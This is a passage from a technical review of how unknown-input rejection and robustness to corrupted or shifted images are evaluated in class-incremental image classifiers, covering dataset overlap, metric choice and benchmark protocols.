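| Outside dataset | Contents | OpenCIL's label | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | objects and animals | near | 70.70 | 84.86 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | objects and animals | near | 72.74 | 83.12 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | far | 86.63 | 62.37 |
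| SVHN | house numbers | far | 62.56 | 96.81 |
| Textures | surfaces and patterns | far | 56.18 | 92.92 |
| Places365 | scenes | far | 73.31 | 82.33 |

MNIST and SVHN both show the digits 0 to 9, yet their AUROCs differ by 24 points. The difference must come largely from appearance, since MNIST has pale strokes on a black background and SVHN consists of colour photographs. A model can reject MNIST because the pictures look strange, even if it is poor at telling taught objects from untaught ones. Leaving MNIST out would lower the average AUROC from 70.35% over six datasets to 67.10% over five.

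The choice of datasets can also change which learner scores higher. On ImageNet-1K, BiC has the highest average AUROC on the near datasets, at 68.64% against 66.99% for FOSTER. On the far datasets, MNIST and Textures, FOSTER leads BiC, 72.39% to 70.94%.

The spread is wider still for a strong model that learns all its classes at once. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested one such ImageNet-1K classifier with 21 detectors and recorded the best result on each outside dataset. The lowest FPR95 ranged from 1.2% on iNaturalist's plants to 65.0% on their own dataset, and the best detector differed between datasets.

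They built that dataset to stop detectors from relying on appearance clues. It contains 655 images from ImageNet-1K's own validation set that were mislabelled and belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish labelled "electric ray". The known and unknown images come from the same collection process, so a detector has less chance to exploit differences in photographic style. However, the images are also hard because people once mistook them for a known class, and over half show close relatives of the class they were labelled as. The 65.0% therefore reflects both the reduced style differences and the images' resemblance to known classes.

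The 655 images would suit Split ImageNet-1K because they remain unknown at every step. But OpenCIL's rule of using a fraction t/T of the outside images after task t of T would leave only about 66 after the first of ten tasks, giving FPR95 a standard error of up to 6 points. Using all 655 would lower that maximum to about 2 points, so it would be better to use the full set after every task when reporting AUROC or FPR95.

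No collection of datasets is a random sample of the inputs a deployed model might receive. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) therefore recommends reporting results for each unknown class as well as the average. A designer who expects certain unfamiliar objects after deployment can then check the results for the most relevant classes.

### Taught classes among the unknowns

An outside dataset can contain classes it is supposed to exclude. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several datasets used as unknowns for ImageNet-1K. Five of these datasets appear in OpenCIL. They counted an image as known if an object from an ImageNet-1K class appeared anywhere in it, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

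The table sets their findings beside the best FPR95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained on the same datasets.

| Outside dataset | Images showing an ImageNet-1K class (%) | Best FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 57.0 | 40.2 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Datasets that overlap more with the taught classes appear harder, partly because the test wrongly penalises a detector for accepting images that contain taught objects. A detector that accepted 95% of the images with taught objects and rejected all the others would still have an FPR95 of about 54% on Species.

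Some of the overlap is in the class labels. Most of the fungi in Species, for example, fit ImageNet-1K's "mushroom" class. Comparing class names will miss overlap that appears only in the images, such as a zebra in a picture labelled "striped" in Textures.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the overlapping images from their Species sample, a vision transformer's false positive rate fell by 25.6 points with maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image's features with those of the training classes. The overlap had therefore also made the difference between the two detectors look smaller than it was.

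OpenCIL's CIFAR-100 tests exclude 2,502 overlapping images from Tiny-ImageNet and 2,727 from Places365. For ImageNet-1K, Miao and colleagues used datasets that others had already selected, including a 10,000-image subset of Species, in which the overlap may differ from 57%.

In continual learning, the overlap grows as the model learns. A picture of a mushroom is a valid unknown only until the model is taught the class "mushroom". If the classes come in random order and each overlapping image shows one taught class, a dataset with 57% overlap at the end has only about 6% after the first of ten tasks. AUROC could therefore fall from task to task even if the model's ability to reject true unknowns stayed the same. A model that had forgotten mushrooms would also get credit for rejecting them.

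The most reliable check is to look at the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues first compared class definitions, then inspected every image, with a classifier's five most likely ImageNet-1K classes shown as a reminder. They discarded ambiguous images and any with a visible ImageNet-1K object. The resulting dataset, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes. It should contain no ImageNet-1K objects and therefore remain out-of-distribution at every step of Split ImageNet-1K. For other datasets, a tester can record which of the benchmark's classes appear in each image and drop the image once the model learns one of them.

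A single inspection may miss images that show a known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed 474 images that earlier annotators had marked as showing no ImageNet-1K class and found that 197 of them did show one. Two people labeled each image independently, with a third brought in when they disagreed.

A test can also mistakenly label an entire class as unknown when the model was trained on it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that treated memos as unknown, although the model had trained on memos and the detector used them as examples of familiar documents. AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance. After retraining without memos, it rose to 91.1%.

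Balachandran proposes a quick test for this mistake, which is to train a simple classifier, with labels, to separate the supposed unknowns from the known images using the model's features. If this classifier is almost perfect but the best ordinary detector has an AUROC below 65%, the unknowns may be a class the model was already taught. Such a class forms a distinct cluster, but the detector has already learned to treat it as familiar.

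The test flagged only one of 24 standard dataset pairings, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unknowns, a pairing OpenCIL also uses. Balachandran attributes the flag to the similarity of the two datasets rather than a leak, so a flag is a reason to inspect the data, not proof of a mistake. The test also looks for whole classes, so it would probably miss a few zebra images among the textures.

### Classes seen in pretraining

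A pretrained network may have seen an outside dataset's classes before the first task, even if none of them appear in the tasks themselves. For example, if a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet learns CIFAR-100 and is tested with Tiny-ImageNet as the unknowns, it has already trained on labeled images of many of the "unknown" classes.

Kim and colleagues measured how common this overlap is. Before pretraining on ImageNet, they removed the 389 of its 1,000 classes that were similar or identical to one in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Pretraining on the other 611 still raised the average final accuracy of DER++ from 46.88% to 66.89%, so much of the benefit of pretraining does not require matching classes. The comparison does not show how much more accuracy the matching classes would have added, or how they would have affected rejection.

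Evidence on rejection is mixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) covers 54 models trained on ImageNet-1K, with unknowns from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection often used for pretraining. It reports that, among the more accurate models, pretraining data markedly affected AUROC even where accuracy barely changed. This fits the idea that seeing unknown classes during pretraining makes them easier to reject, but broader pretraining also teaches more varied features, which could help with any unknown class.

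Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K did not help noticeably more with NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K than with those that do not. The Galápagos fur seal is an example of how little earlier exposure can help. A vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K recognised 92% of these images as fur seals. Yet when a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K was then used for ImageNet-1K, it accepted 98% of them as known, even with Mahalanobis distance, the best detector in the study, and often mistook them for sea lions.

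A tester can check for this problem by identifying which unknown classes also appear in the pretraining data and reporting AUROC separately for the overlapping and non-overlapping classes. If only the overlapping classes become easier to reject after pretraining, the result depends on prior exposure. Repeating the experiment with a network that has never trained on those classes is a stronger check. Kim and colleagues released their 611-class network for this kind of use. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) uses their list of removed classes to check that its accuracy gains did not come from pretraining overlap. A fair comparison would also need a network pretrained with 389 randomly chosen classes removed, because less pretraining data could itself weaken rejection.

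These checks are harder for models such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images instead of a fixed list of classes. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) reports strong results from CLIP without any further training, but warns that some of the test classes may have appeared in CLIP's training data.

### Tuning to familiar datasets

Researchers have used many of the same outside datasets for years, and a detector can become well suited to those datasets. This happens most directly when researchers choose a detector's settings by its performance on the unknown images used in the final test, as in several earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues cite. For their own benchmark, Zhang and colleagues set aside separate unknown images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the final test. For CIFAR-100, these images come from 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes.

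Very simple images can reveal weaknesses that the usual datasets miss. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on 17 kinds of artificial image, including plain black, white and grey ones such as a faulty camera might produce. They suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. With one pretrained vision transformer, ViM, a detector that combines features and logits, clearly beat maximum softmax probability on NINCO. With the same network, ViM accepted every plain white image, while maximum softmax probability rejected them all.

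That failure shows that a method can succeed on the usual photographs and still fail on much simpler inputs, though it does not prove that anyone tuned ViM to those photographs. A continual learning benchmark could easily add the artificial images at every step, since they can never overlap with a class the model learns later.

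## Testing rejection with classes not yet taught

A class-incremental benchmark can test rejection using the classes a model has not yet learned. After a model learns three of the ten tasks in Split CIFAR-100, 70 classes remain, with 7,000 test images in total. A tester can treat these images as unknown, then count each one as known once the model learns its class.

Using classes not yet taught as the unknowns avoids some of the problems with outside datasets. Known and unknown images share a photographic style, and nobody has to collect new ones. The class labels also show when each image stops being unknown. The test is realistic for many uses. *Continual Novelty Detection* (Aljundi, Olmeda Reino et al., 2021) gives the example of a driving system that has learned cars and pedestrians and then encounters bicycles and motorcycles, which its developers may later teach it.

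The drawback is that nearly all the untaught classes resemble the taught ones. A model that rejects untaught animals may still accept a plain white image, so images from outside the benchmark remain useful.

Untaught classes tend to be harder to detect when they come from the same dataset as the taught ones. In *incDFM*, Rios, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) tested several detectors on a frozen pretrained network. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 75.2% when every new class came from CIFAR-10, and 94.7% when each new task was a different dataset (flowers, then scenes, then birds). Maximum softmax probability had a much smaller gap, at 66.6% against 69.4%. These comparisons are rough because the two sequences also differ in content, but Aljundi and colleagues likewise measured lower AUROCs on Tiny-ImageNet than on a sequence of eight datasets. In their plots of the network's features,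 the untaught Tiny-ImageNet classes lay between the clusters of taught ones.

### The next task or all later tasks

He and Zhu (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning*, test the model just before it learns each task after the first, using only that task's classes as unknowns. A sequence of N tasks therefore has N − 1 tests. They have in mind a system such as a food-recognition app that receives unlabelled photographs and must identify the new dishes before it can learn them. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, follow the same protocol.

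Gupta and colleagues instead count all later tasks as unknown, as Aljundi and colleagues did. *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines* (2022) similarly describes a fixed test set in which the number of unknowns falls as the model learns more classes. After three of ten tasks on CIFAR-100, the test has 3,000 known images. It has 1,000 unknown images if only one later task counts as unknown, and 7,000 if all later tasks do.

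Using only the next task's classes as unknowns suits a learner that has to sort an incoming batch into old and new classes. It also keeps the number of unknown classes constant. But each class serves as an unknown only once, so two successive tests have no unknown classes in common. If AUROC falls between them, the second group of classes may simply be harder to reject.

Testing on classes from all later tasks suits a deployed model that could encounter any untaught class, including those it won't be taught until much later. Successive tests overlap, since 80 of the 90 classes unknown after task 1 are still unknown after task 2.

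However, averaging over the tests weights the classes very unequally. The last task's classes are unknown in all nine tests and are the only unknowns in the ninth. They account for 31% of the weight on unknown classes in the average AUROC, compared with 1% for the classes of task 2. When only the next task's classes serve as unknowns, each task from the second onwards accounts for 11%. A result based on all later tasks depends heavily on which classes come last, so a tester should average over several class orders.

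Papers also differ in which images count as known. Aljundi and colleagues include only images that the model currently classifies correctly. This probably raises AUROC, because it removes many images that a detector would confuse with unknowns. In one of their Tiny-ImageNet experiments, they tried to separate unknown images from forgotten ones, which the model had once classified correctly but no longer did. The model was trained with a replay method that stored 25 images per class. With maximum softmax probability, the lowest possible error rate near the end of the sequence was 46.5%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The replay method's final average accuracy was 26.20%, so by then counting only correctly classified images excludes most images of taught classes. Gupta and colleagues describe no such rule, so their AUROCs are not directly comparable with those of Aljundi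 and colleagues.

### Results for over 450 combinations

Gupta and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They trained 15 continual learners on CIFAR-100, split into 5, 10 or 20 equal tasks, and paired each learner with 14 detectors, for 210 combinations. They then trained six of the learners with each of three techniques meant to improve detection. Pairing these 18 models with the same 14 detectors gave another 252 combinations. All the models used a small network called ResNet-32, and the replay methods stored 2,000 images. The researchers ran every experiment three times with different class orders.

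The paper is unclear about when the tests took place. One sentence refers to a detector "applied to the final model", which suggests a single test at the end, but no later classes would remain then to serve as unknowns. Elsewhere, the paper describes repeating training, calibration and evaluation for each task, with all later tasks as unknowns, and averaging the results. The AUROCs are therefore almost certainly averages over tests after every task except the last. The code, which Gupta and colleagues plan to release once a journal accepts the paper, should settle the question.

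The table shows six learners with ten tasks. Accuracy is average incremental accuracy, and AUROC uses maximum softmax probability. The paper lists AUROC for the models with modified training and puts the change from ordinary training in brackets. Subtracting that change gives the ordinary values shown here. The last two columns show the effect of outlier exposure, one of the three training techniques.

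| Learner | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy change with outlier exposure | AUROC change with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 76.30 | 74.48 | −3.67 | +2.41 |
| BiC | 62.02 | 64.67 | −6.15 | +7.42 |
| DynamicER | 59.62 | 58.30 | +6.86 | +2.53 |
| iCaRL | 57.68 | 62.77 | −32.80 | −7.62 |
| ER-ACE | 57.16 | 65.51 | −6.48 | +0.61 |
| Replay | 54.40 | 64.78 | −0.31 | +6.89 |
| LwF | 45.57 | 61.33 | −19.31 | −1.95 |

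DynamicER, which expands its network for each task, classifies much better than LwF but is worse at rejecting unknowns with 5, 10 and 20 tasks. With 20 tasks, DynamicER has an average incremental accuracy of 58.09% but an AUROC of 54.00%, close to chance. With ten tasks, BiC and plain replay have almost the same AUROC, although their accuracies differ by more than seven points.

Joint training is best on both accuracy and rejection, so the two are somewhat related. Among the six continual learners, however, the correlation between the accuracy and rejection rankings is only −0.14. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a strong learner is "necessary but not sufficient" for good detection. The comparison between LwF and DynamicER supports "not sufficient" but makes "necessary" hard to defend. The AUROC table has no error ranges, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

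#### Simple and calibrated detectors

The most reliable detectors were the simplest, which need only the model's current outputs: maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, the energy score and entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the classes. Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax, which rely on statistics from training data, had much lower AUROCs with almost every learner.

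The likely reason is that these statistics become outdated. After each task, Gupta and colleagues calculated them for the new classes but did not recalculate them for the old ones. If later training moves the features of cat images, the stored average for cats no longer matches them, and the detector may treat an ordinary cat as unfamiliar. Aljundi and colleagues also found maximum softmax probability best overall and Mahalanobis distance much weaker, and offered the same explanation.

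Rios and colleagues' results partly support this account. Their network was frozen, so its features could not move, and Mahalanobis distance beat maximum softmax probability on three of four datasets. On the fourth, iNaturalist, its AUROC was lower, at 60.9% against 70.3%. In one exception among Gupta and colleagues' combinations, Mahalanobis distance worked better with iCaRL than with joint training, by 12%. They suggest this is because iCaRL also classifies images by their distance from class averages.

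#### The cost of changing the training

Outlier exposure trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when given images from outside the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues used 300,000 such images from Tiny Images, a large web collection. Without outlier exposure, the protocol has the advantage of needing no outside data. CIFAR-100's images also come from Tiny Images, so a tester has to make sure that the outside images include none of the later classes. Otherwise the model would be trained on classes that the test treats as unfamiliar.

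Outlier exposure's effect on accuracy varied greatly between learners. Plain replay gained almost seven points of AUROC with practically no loss of accuracy, and DynamicER improved on both measures. BiC gained more AUROC but lost six points of accuracy. Both measures fell for iCaRL and LwF, and iCaRL lost more than half its accuracy. LwF's result may be partly due to the lower learning rate that Gupta and colleagues used when training it with outlier exposure.

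The other two techniques differed in their effect on accuracy. LogitNorm, which removes the effect of the logits' overall size during training, raised BiC's AUROC by 2.19 points but lowered its accuracy by 24.27 points. PixMix raised AUROC for all six learners and accuracy for all except ER-ACE, whose accuracy fell by 2.12 points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these techniques markedly improve detection but usually reduce accuracy, which fits some of the techniques much better than others.

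### How the proportions affect the metrics

When all later classes are unknowns, the proportions of known and unknown images change after every task. With ten tasks on CIFAR-100, the test has 1,000 known images and 9,000 unknown ones after task 1, and 9,000 known and 1,000 unknown after task 9.

The falling share of unknown images distorts average precision. If a detector assigns scores at random, its average precision equals the share of positive images in the test, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022) explains. With unknown images as positives, that share is 90% after task 1 and 10% after task 9. Rejection would therefore appear to get much worse, even though the detector was guessing throughout.

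The random detector's expected AUROC and FPR95 stay at 50% and 95%, since neither depends on the proportions. Siblini and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, attribute the difference to precision, which combines counts from both groups of images instead of using one group at a time.

Precision here is the share of rejected images that really are unknown. Suppose a share u of all test images is unknown, and the detector rejects a share r of the unknown images and a share f of the known ones. Then:

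precision = u × r / (u × r + (1 − u) × f)

If a detector rejects 60% of unknown images and 20% of known ones at every step, then after task 1 it rejects 5,400 unknown images and 200 known ones, a precision of 96%. After task 9 it rejects 600 unknown images and 1,800 known ones, a precision of 25%. The detector still tells the two apart as well as before, but there are now far more known images to reject by mistake.

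#### The effect in published results

The next-task version has the same problem, since the number of known images grows while the number of unknown images stays the same. He and Zhu report results on CIFAR-100 for three task sizes, with known images as positives. The first two columns of numbers below give their results for maximum softmax probability. The last column gives the average score a random detector would get, based on the share of known images in each test.

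| Tasks | AUROC | Average precision | Average precision of a random detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks of 5 classes | 67.9 | 94.7 | 86.3 |
| 10 tasks of 10 classes | 68.5 | 89.9 | 78.6 |
| 5 tasks of 20 classes | 68.1 | 83.4 | 67.9 |

AUROC barely changes as the tasks get larger. Average precision falls, which makes detection seem much worse, but a random detector's average precision falls by more.

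The proportions can also make an improvement look small. He and Zhu's detector corrects for a bias towards recent classes and takes into account how clearly the model chooses among the classes of one task. With tasks of five classes, it raises AUROC by 7.5 points over maximum softmax probability but average precision by only 1.2, because average precision is already close to its maximum. With tasks of 20 classes, it raises AUROC by 4.8 points and average precision by 4.0. The detector therefore appears to help more with larger tasks when judged by average precision, but less when judged by AUROC.

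Rios and colleagues varied the ratio of new to old images on CIFAR-10, with new images as positives. As the ratio went from 1:1 to 1:4, the average precision of maximum softmax probability fell from 63.5% to 34.6%. A random detector's average precision would fall from 50% to 20% over the same range, so the margin over random was 13.5 points at 1:1 and 14.6 at 1:4. Rios and colleagues interpret the old images as distractors that make detection harder, but these figures are little evidence that the detector itself got worse.

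Their own method, incDFM, fell only from 98.2% to 95.0%, and they describe it as more robust to imbalance. A detector that separates old from new almost perfectly will have high average precision at all of these ratios, so the small drop may only reflect how well incDFM separated them to begin with. The proportions could still have some real effect in this experiment, because the models train on the images they flag as new. AUROC at each ratio would help separate the two explanations.

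#### Is an equal ratio unrealistic?

Gupta and colleagues criticise OpenCIL as unrealistic because it tests equal numbers of known and unknown images. This objection matters little for AUROC and FPR95, the only detection metrics in their own benchmark.

The ratio of unknown to known images does affect average precision, which OpenCIL also reports, but using equal numbers of each keeps the scores comparable across steps. Gupta and colleagues' proportions are no more realistic than equal numbers, because they depend on how many tasks have been completed, and few deployed systems would receive nine unknown images for every known one.

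*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out that whether a metric should depend on the proportions is a matter of context. Someone who reviews every rejected image wants to know what share of the rejections are mistakes, which AUROC does not show. The tester can calculate this by putting the expected share of unknown images into the formula, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends. If 5% of the images in use are unknown, the detector from the earlier example has a precision of about 14%, so roughly six out of seven rejections are mistakes. The proportions in the test set do not affect this calculation.

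### Reserving classes that the model never learns

AUROC corrects for the number of unknown images but not for which classes they come from. When all later tasks count as unknown, the unknown set shrinks from 90 classes to ten as training proceeds, and those ten may be easier or harder to reject than average.

The untaught classes also tend to become more similar to the taught ones as training proceeds. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five related classes, such as maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees. If the classes come in random order, an untaught class has on average 0.4 taught classes in its group after the first of ten tasks and 3.6 after the ninth. Pine is probably easier to reject before the model has learned any of the other four trees than after it has learned them all. AUROC may therefore fall even if the model has forgotten nothing.

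After the last task, no untaught classes remain to serve as unknowns. In a ten-task benchmark, AUROC can therefore be measured only after tasks 1 to 9, so it doesn't describe the same model as final average accuracy, which is measured after task 10. The final model is the one most likely to go into use, but it has no rejection score.

A tester can keep unknown classes available at every step, including the last, by reserving some that the model never learns. On CIFAR-100, the model could learn 80 classes in ten tasks of eight, leaving 20 as unknowns throughout. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) describes an early version of this design, which splits ImageNet's test data into 500 known and 500 unknown categories and uses both at every stage.

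The difficulty of the test depends on which classes the tester reserves. If the tester reserves one class from each of the 20 groups, the model eventually learns four relatives of every reserved class, and the same reserved classes become harder to reject as it does. Reserving four whole groups largely removes this effect, because the model never learns any class from those groups, but it probably also makes the test easier. The tester could cover both cases by reserving two whole groups and one class from each of ten others, and should then report results for the two kinds separately.

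Even with reserved classes, the share of unknown images in the test would fall from 71% after the first task (2,000 unknown and 800 known) to 20% after the last (2,000 unknown and 8,000 known). A random detector's average precision for unknowns would fall by the same amount, so AUROC and FPR95 are still better for comparing steps.

The main drawback of reserving 20 classes is that the model's accuracy is not comparable with published results for Split CIFAR-100, because it trains on 40,000 images instead of 50,000 and ends up choosing among 80 classes instead of 100. A researcher who needs that comparison has to train a second model on all 100 classes. The result also depends on which 20 classes are reserved. Five runs, each reserving a different 20, would let every class serve as an unknown once. Researchers usually repeat experiments anyway, so they could change the reserved classes and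 the class order together, but then they could not separate the two effects.

ImageNet-100 uses only 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, so the other 900 can serve as reserved classes without any change to the training. The tester needs to process both sets of images identically and should not start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, because it would already have been trained on the reserved classes. CIFAR-100 has no spare classes. CIFAR-10 is the closest substitute because its small photographs come from the same web collection, but a few of its classes closely resemble taught ones, such as "truck" and CIFAR-100's "pickup truck".

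## Testing known classes under changed conditions

Robustness also depends on whether a model still recognises the classes it has learned when their images change. A tester can artificially damage the test images, show the same classes in another style or setting, or use photographs from a later date. Each of these tests is more realistic than the one before, but gives the tester less control over what differs between the training and test images.

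In all of these tests, the model has to label the changed images before it has trained on them. In continual test-time adaptation, however, the model keeps updating its weights on a stream of unlabeled changed images while it classifies them. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) survey this approach in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*.

### Artificial corruptions

CIFAR-100-C contains corrupted copies of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. There are 15 standard types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image. Some studies add four types, for a total of 95 versions.

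The dataset was not designed for continual learning, so a tester has to keep only images from the classes taught so far. After three of ten tasks, each corruption at each severity has 3,000 usable images. The other 7,000 show classes the model has not learned, and counting them would cap accuracy at 30%. The usable images are easy to select because each corrupted image has the same label as its original. The tester can then compare accuracy on clean and corrupted versions of the same photographs at the same step, which isolates the effect of the corruption.

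Testing on all 75 versions after each of ten tasks takes about 4.1 million classifications, compared with 55,000 for the clean images. Studies differ widely in which types and severities they use. *PASS++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used every standard type but only the mildest severity. *LCA* (Tran, Vargas and Than, 2026) averaged over all 19 types and five severities. *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* (Kundargi, Thopalli and Gokhale, 2026) used three types and three severities.

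| Study | Types | Severities | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 15 | 1 | accuracy for each type, at each step and averaged over steps |
| Tran and colleagues | 19 | 1 to 5 | one overall mean, the mean at severity 5, and accuracy for each type |
| Kundargi and colleagues | 3 | 1, 3 and 5 | accuracy after each task, for each type and severity |

#### Mild noise can be costly

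Zhu and colleagues trained their models on half of the CIFAR-100 classes first, then on the rest in ten steps of five classes. One model, DER, adds a new feature extractor at each step (it is unrelated to the replay method DER++). Its average incremental accuracy fell from 66.73% on clean images to 47.79% on images with the mildest level of Gaussian noise, a relative drop of more than a quarter. All 15 corruptions lowered accuracy, but brightness, snow and fog lowered it less.

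Zhu and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of their own method, PASS++, after every step under different corruptions. Such curves show changes between steps that an average hides. DER's average gap of 19 points, for example, could come from a gap of 19 points at every step or from one that grows from 9 to 29. Only a growing gap would suggest that later training reduces robustness.

#### Is the gain specific to corrupted images?

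Local classifier alignment (LCA) is meant to make a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. Tran and colleagues add small modules to a pretrained vision transformer, train them on each task, and merge them. They then retrain the classifier on artificial features drawn from a normal distribution for each class. The training loss includes a penalty when two samples from the same class have different losses.

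This retraining raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by just over 2 points, and average incremental accuracy on the clean images from 92.8% to 94.8%. Tran and colleagues do not state at which step they tested the corrupted images, so the two gains may not be directly comparable. Still, the similar size of the gains suggests that the model may have become better at classifying images in general, rather than more resistant to corruption in particular.

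Tran and colleagues also used CIFAR-100-P, in which each image appears in many slightly altered versions, for example shifted or rotated. Accuracy there rose by 2.5 points. Their overall robustness score is the mean of the two accuracies:

robustness = (accuracy on CIFAR-100-C + accuracy on CIFAR-100-P) / 2

A model with 60% accuracy on corruptions and 90% on small alterations gets the same score, 75%, as one with 70% and 80%. The choice between them would depend on whether the operator expects bad weather or a slightly unsteady camera. Tran and colleagues describe the test on small alterations as a measure of prediction stability, but their formula averages accuracy. A model that labels every version of a dog image "cat" would therefore score zero on those images, even though its predictions are stable.

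Kundargi and colleagues found a gain that is harder to attribute to better classification alone. Their method, SACK, compares descriptions of the new classes with concepts the model has already learned, such as "round ears", and at first trains more often on the classes that match best. They added it to iCaRL and tested the model under contrast changes, frost and JPEG compression. At severities 1 and 3, SACK often raised accuracy by 3 to 5%. On clean images, it raised final average accuracy by only 1.15 points, from 49.35% to 50.50%. The two gains are only loosely comparable, because the corruption results cover every step while the clean figure is for the last one.

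SACK's advantage almost disappeared at severity 5, possibly because the images were too damaged to give either model much usable information. Kundargi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SACK performs better at all severities, which is hard to reconcile with their own description of the severity 5 results.

#### What one severity or one average hides

Here are two invented models, with accuracy in percent at each severity:

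| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 65 | 60 | 45 | 10 | 50 |
| Model B | 56 | 53 | 50 | 47 | 44 | 50 |

Model A leads by 14 points at severity 1, but model B leads by 34 at severity 5. Their mean scores across severities are equal, although model A would be nearly useless in a heavy storm.

Averaging over corruption types can hide just as much. If a model loses 19 points under Gaussian noise and 4 under each of the other 14 corruptions, its average loss is only 5 points. That figure would be very misleading for an operator whose camera produces noisy images at night.

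Averages over 15 and 19 types are not comparable either. If a model's accuracy is 10 points higher on the four extra types than on the standard 15, its 19-type average will be 2.1 points higher than its 15-type average. That difference is as large as the gain from LCA.

The three corruption studies measure only accuracy, which also misses cases where a system rejects an image that its model labels correctly. A tester could set the rejection threshold on clean images and then count the corrupted images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. If the model labels 80 of 100 foggy images correctly but the system rejects 30 of those 80, the count is 50.

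### Unseen domains

Corruptions alter the whole picture but leave the object, its pose and its surroundings the same, whereas real changes often affect these. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, describe how a model can keep its accuracy while its attention drifts from a bird's beak to the foliage behind it. Ordinary test images and blurred copies of them may not expose this if they contain the same kind of foliage. Elisha and colleagues therefore also test class-incremental models on two separate collections of photographs, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

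A more systematic approach is to divide a dataset by domain, meaning a style or setting such as sketches, paintings or a particular kind of lighting. *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on each task in one randomly chosen domain, then tests whether it recognises the task's classes in all the others. One of the paper's examples is a diagnostic system that learns from one hospital's scans at a time but has to work with other hospitals' equipment and patients.

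#### The scores

Suppose a model learns cats and dogs from photographs, cows and horses from sketches, and sheep and goats from paintings. The table gives invented final accuracies in percent, with the training domain of each task in bold.

| Classes | Photographs | Sketches | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | **90** | 50 | 70 |
| Cows and horses | 60 | **80** | 40 |
| Sheep and goats | 65 | 45 | **85** |

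Let a(t, d) be the final accuracy on the classes of task t in domain d. There are T tasks and D domains, and dₜ is the domain in which the model learned task t. Yan and colleagues define these scores:

- In-domain accuracy = (1/T) Σₜ a(t, dₜ). Here it is (90 + 80 + 85) / 3 = 85%.
- Out-of-domain accuracy = (1/T) Σₜ [the mean of a(t, d) over all d ≠ dₜ]. The three tasks have means of 60, 50 and 55, so the score is 55%.
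- Worst-domain accuracy = (1/T) Σₜ [the minimum of a(t, d) over all d ≠ dₜ]. Here it is (50 + 40 + 45) / 3 = 45%.
- All-domain accuracy = (1/T) Σₜ [the mean of a(t, d) over all D domains], or 65%.

Yan and colleagues use all-domain accuracy as their main score. In-domain accuracy has a weight of 1/D in this score, where D is the number of domains, so with four domains a perfect in-domain result contributes only 25 points.

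Their forgetting score compares each final accuracy with the best accuracy at any step, written aᵢ(t, d) for step i:

forgetting = (1/T) Σₜ (1/D) Σ_d [maxᵢ aᵢ(t, d) − a_T(t, d)]

If accuracy on sketches of cats and dogs had once been 65%, that cell would contribute a loss of 15 points. Unlike the standard measure from Chaudhry and colleagues, this average includes the last task, on which accuracy cannot yet have fallen. With five tasks, including it lowers the score by a fifth.

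As with ordinary forgetting, a low value can mean that the model never learned much. On CORe50, a dataset of objects in 11 settings with different lighting and backgrounds, a prompt method called HiDe had less forgetting than SLCA (4.03 points compared with 7.27), but its all-domain accuracy was 32.21%, compared with 82.23% for SLCA.

#### High accuracy in one domain, almost none in others

Yan and colleagues tested existing methods with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. DigitsDG contains the ten digits in four styles, including MNIST and SVHN, and the model learns two digits per task. DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles, from photographs to quick drawings, divided into ten tasks.

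RanPAC projects pretrained features into a much larger space and classifies them using statistics shared by all classes. L2P selects prompts from a common pool. SLCA updates the whole network slowly and then corrects the classifier using the stored mean and covariance of each class's features.

| Method | DigitsDG in-domain | Out-of-domain | Worst domain | DomainNet in-domain | Out-of-domain | Worst domain |
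|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 89.25 | 1.44 | 0.06 | 67.77 | 30.57 | 2.15 |
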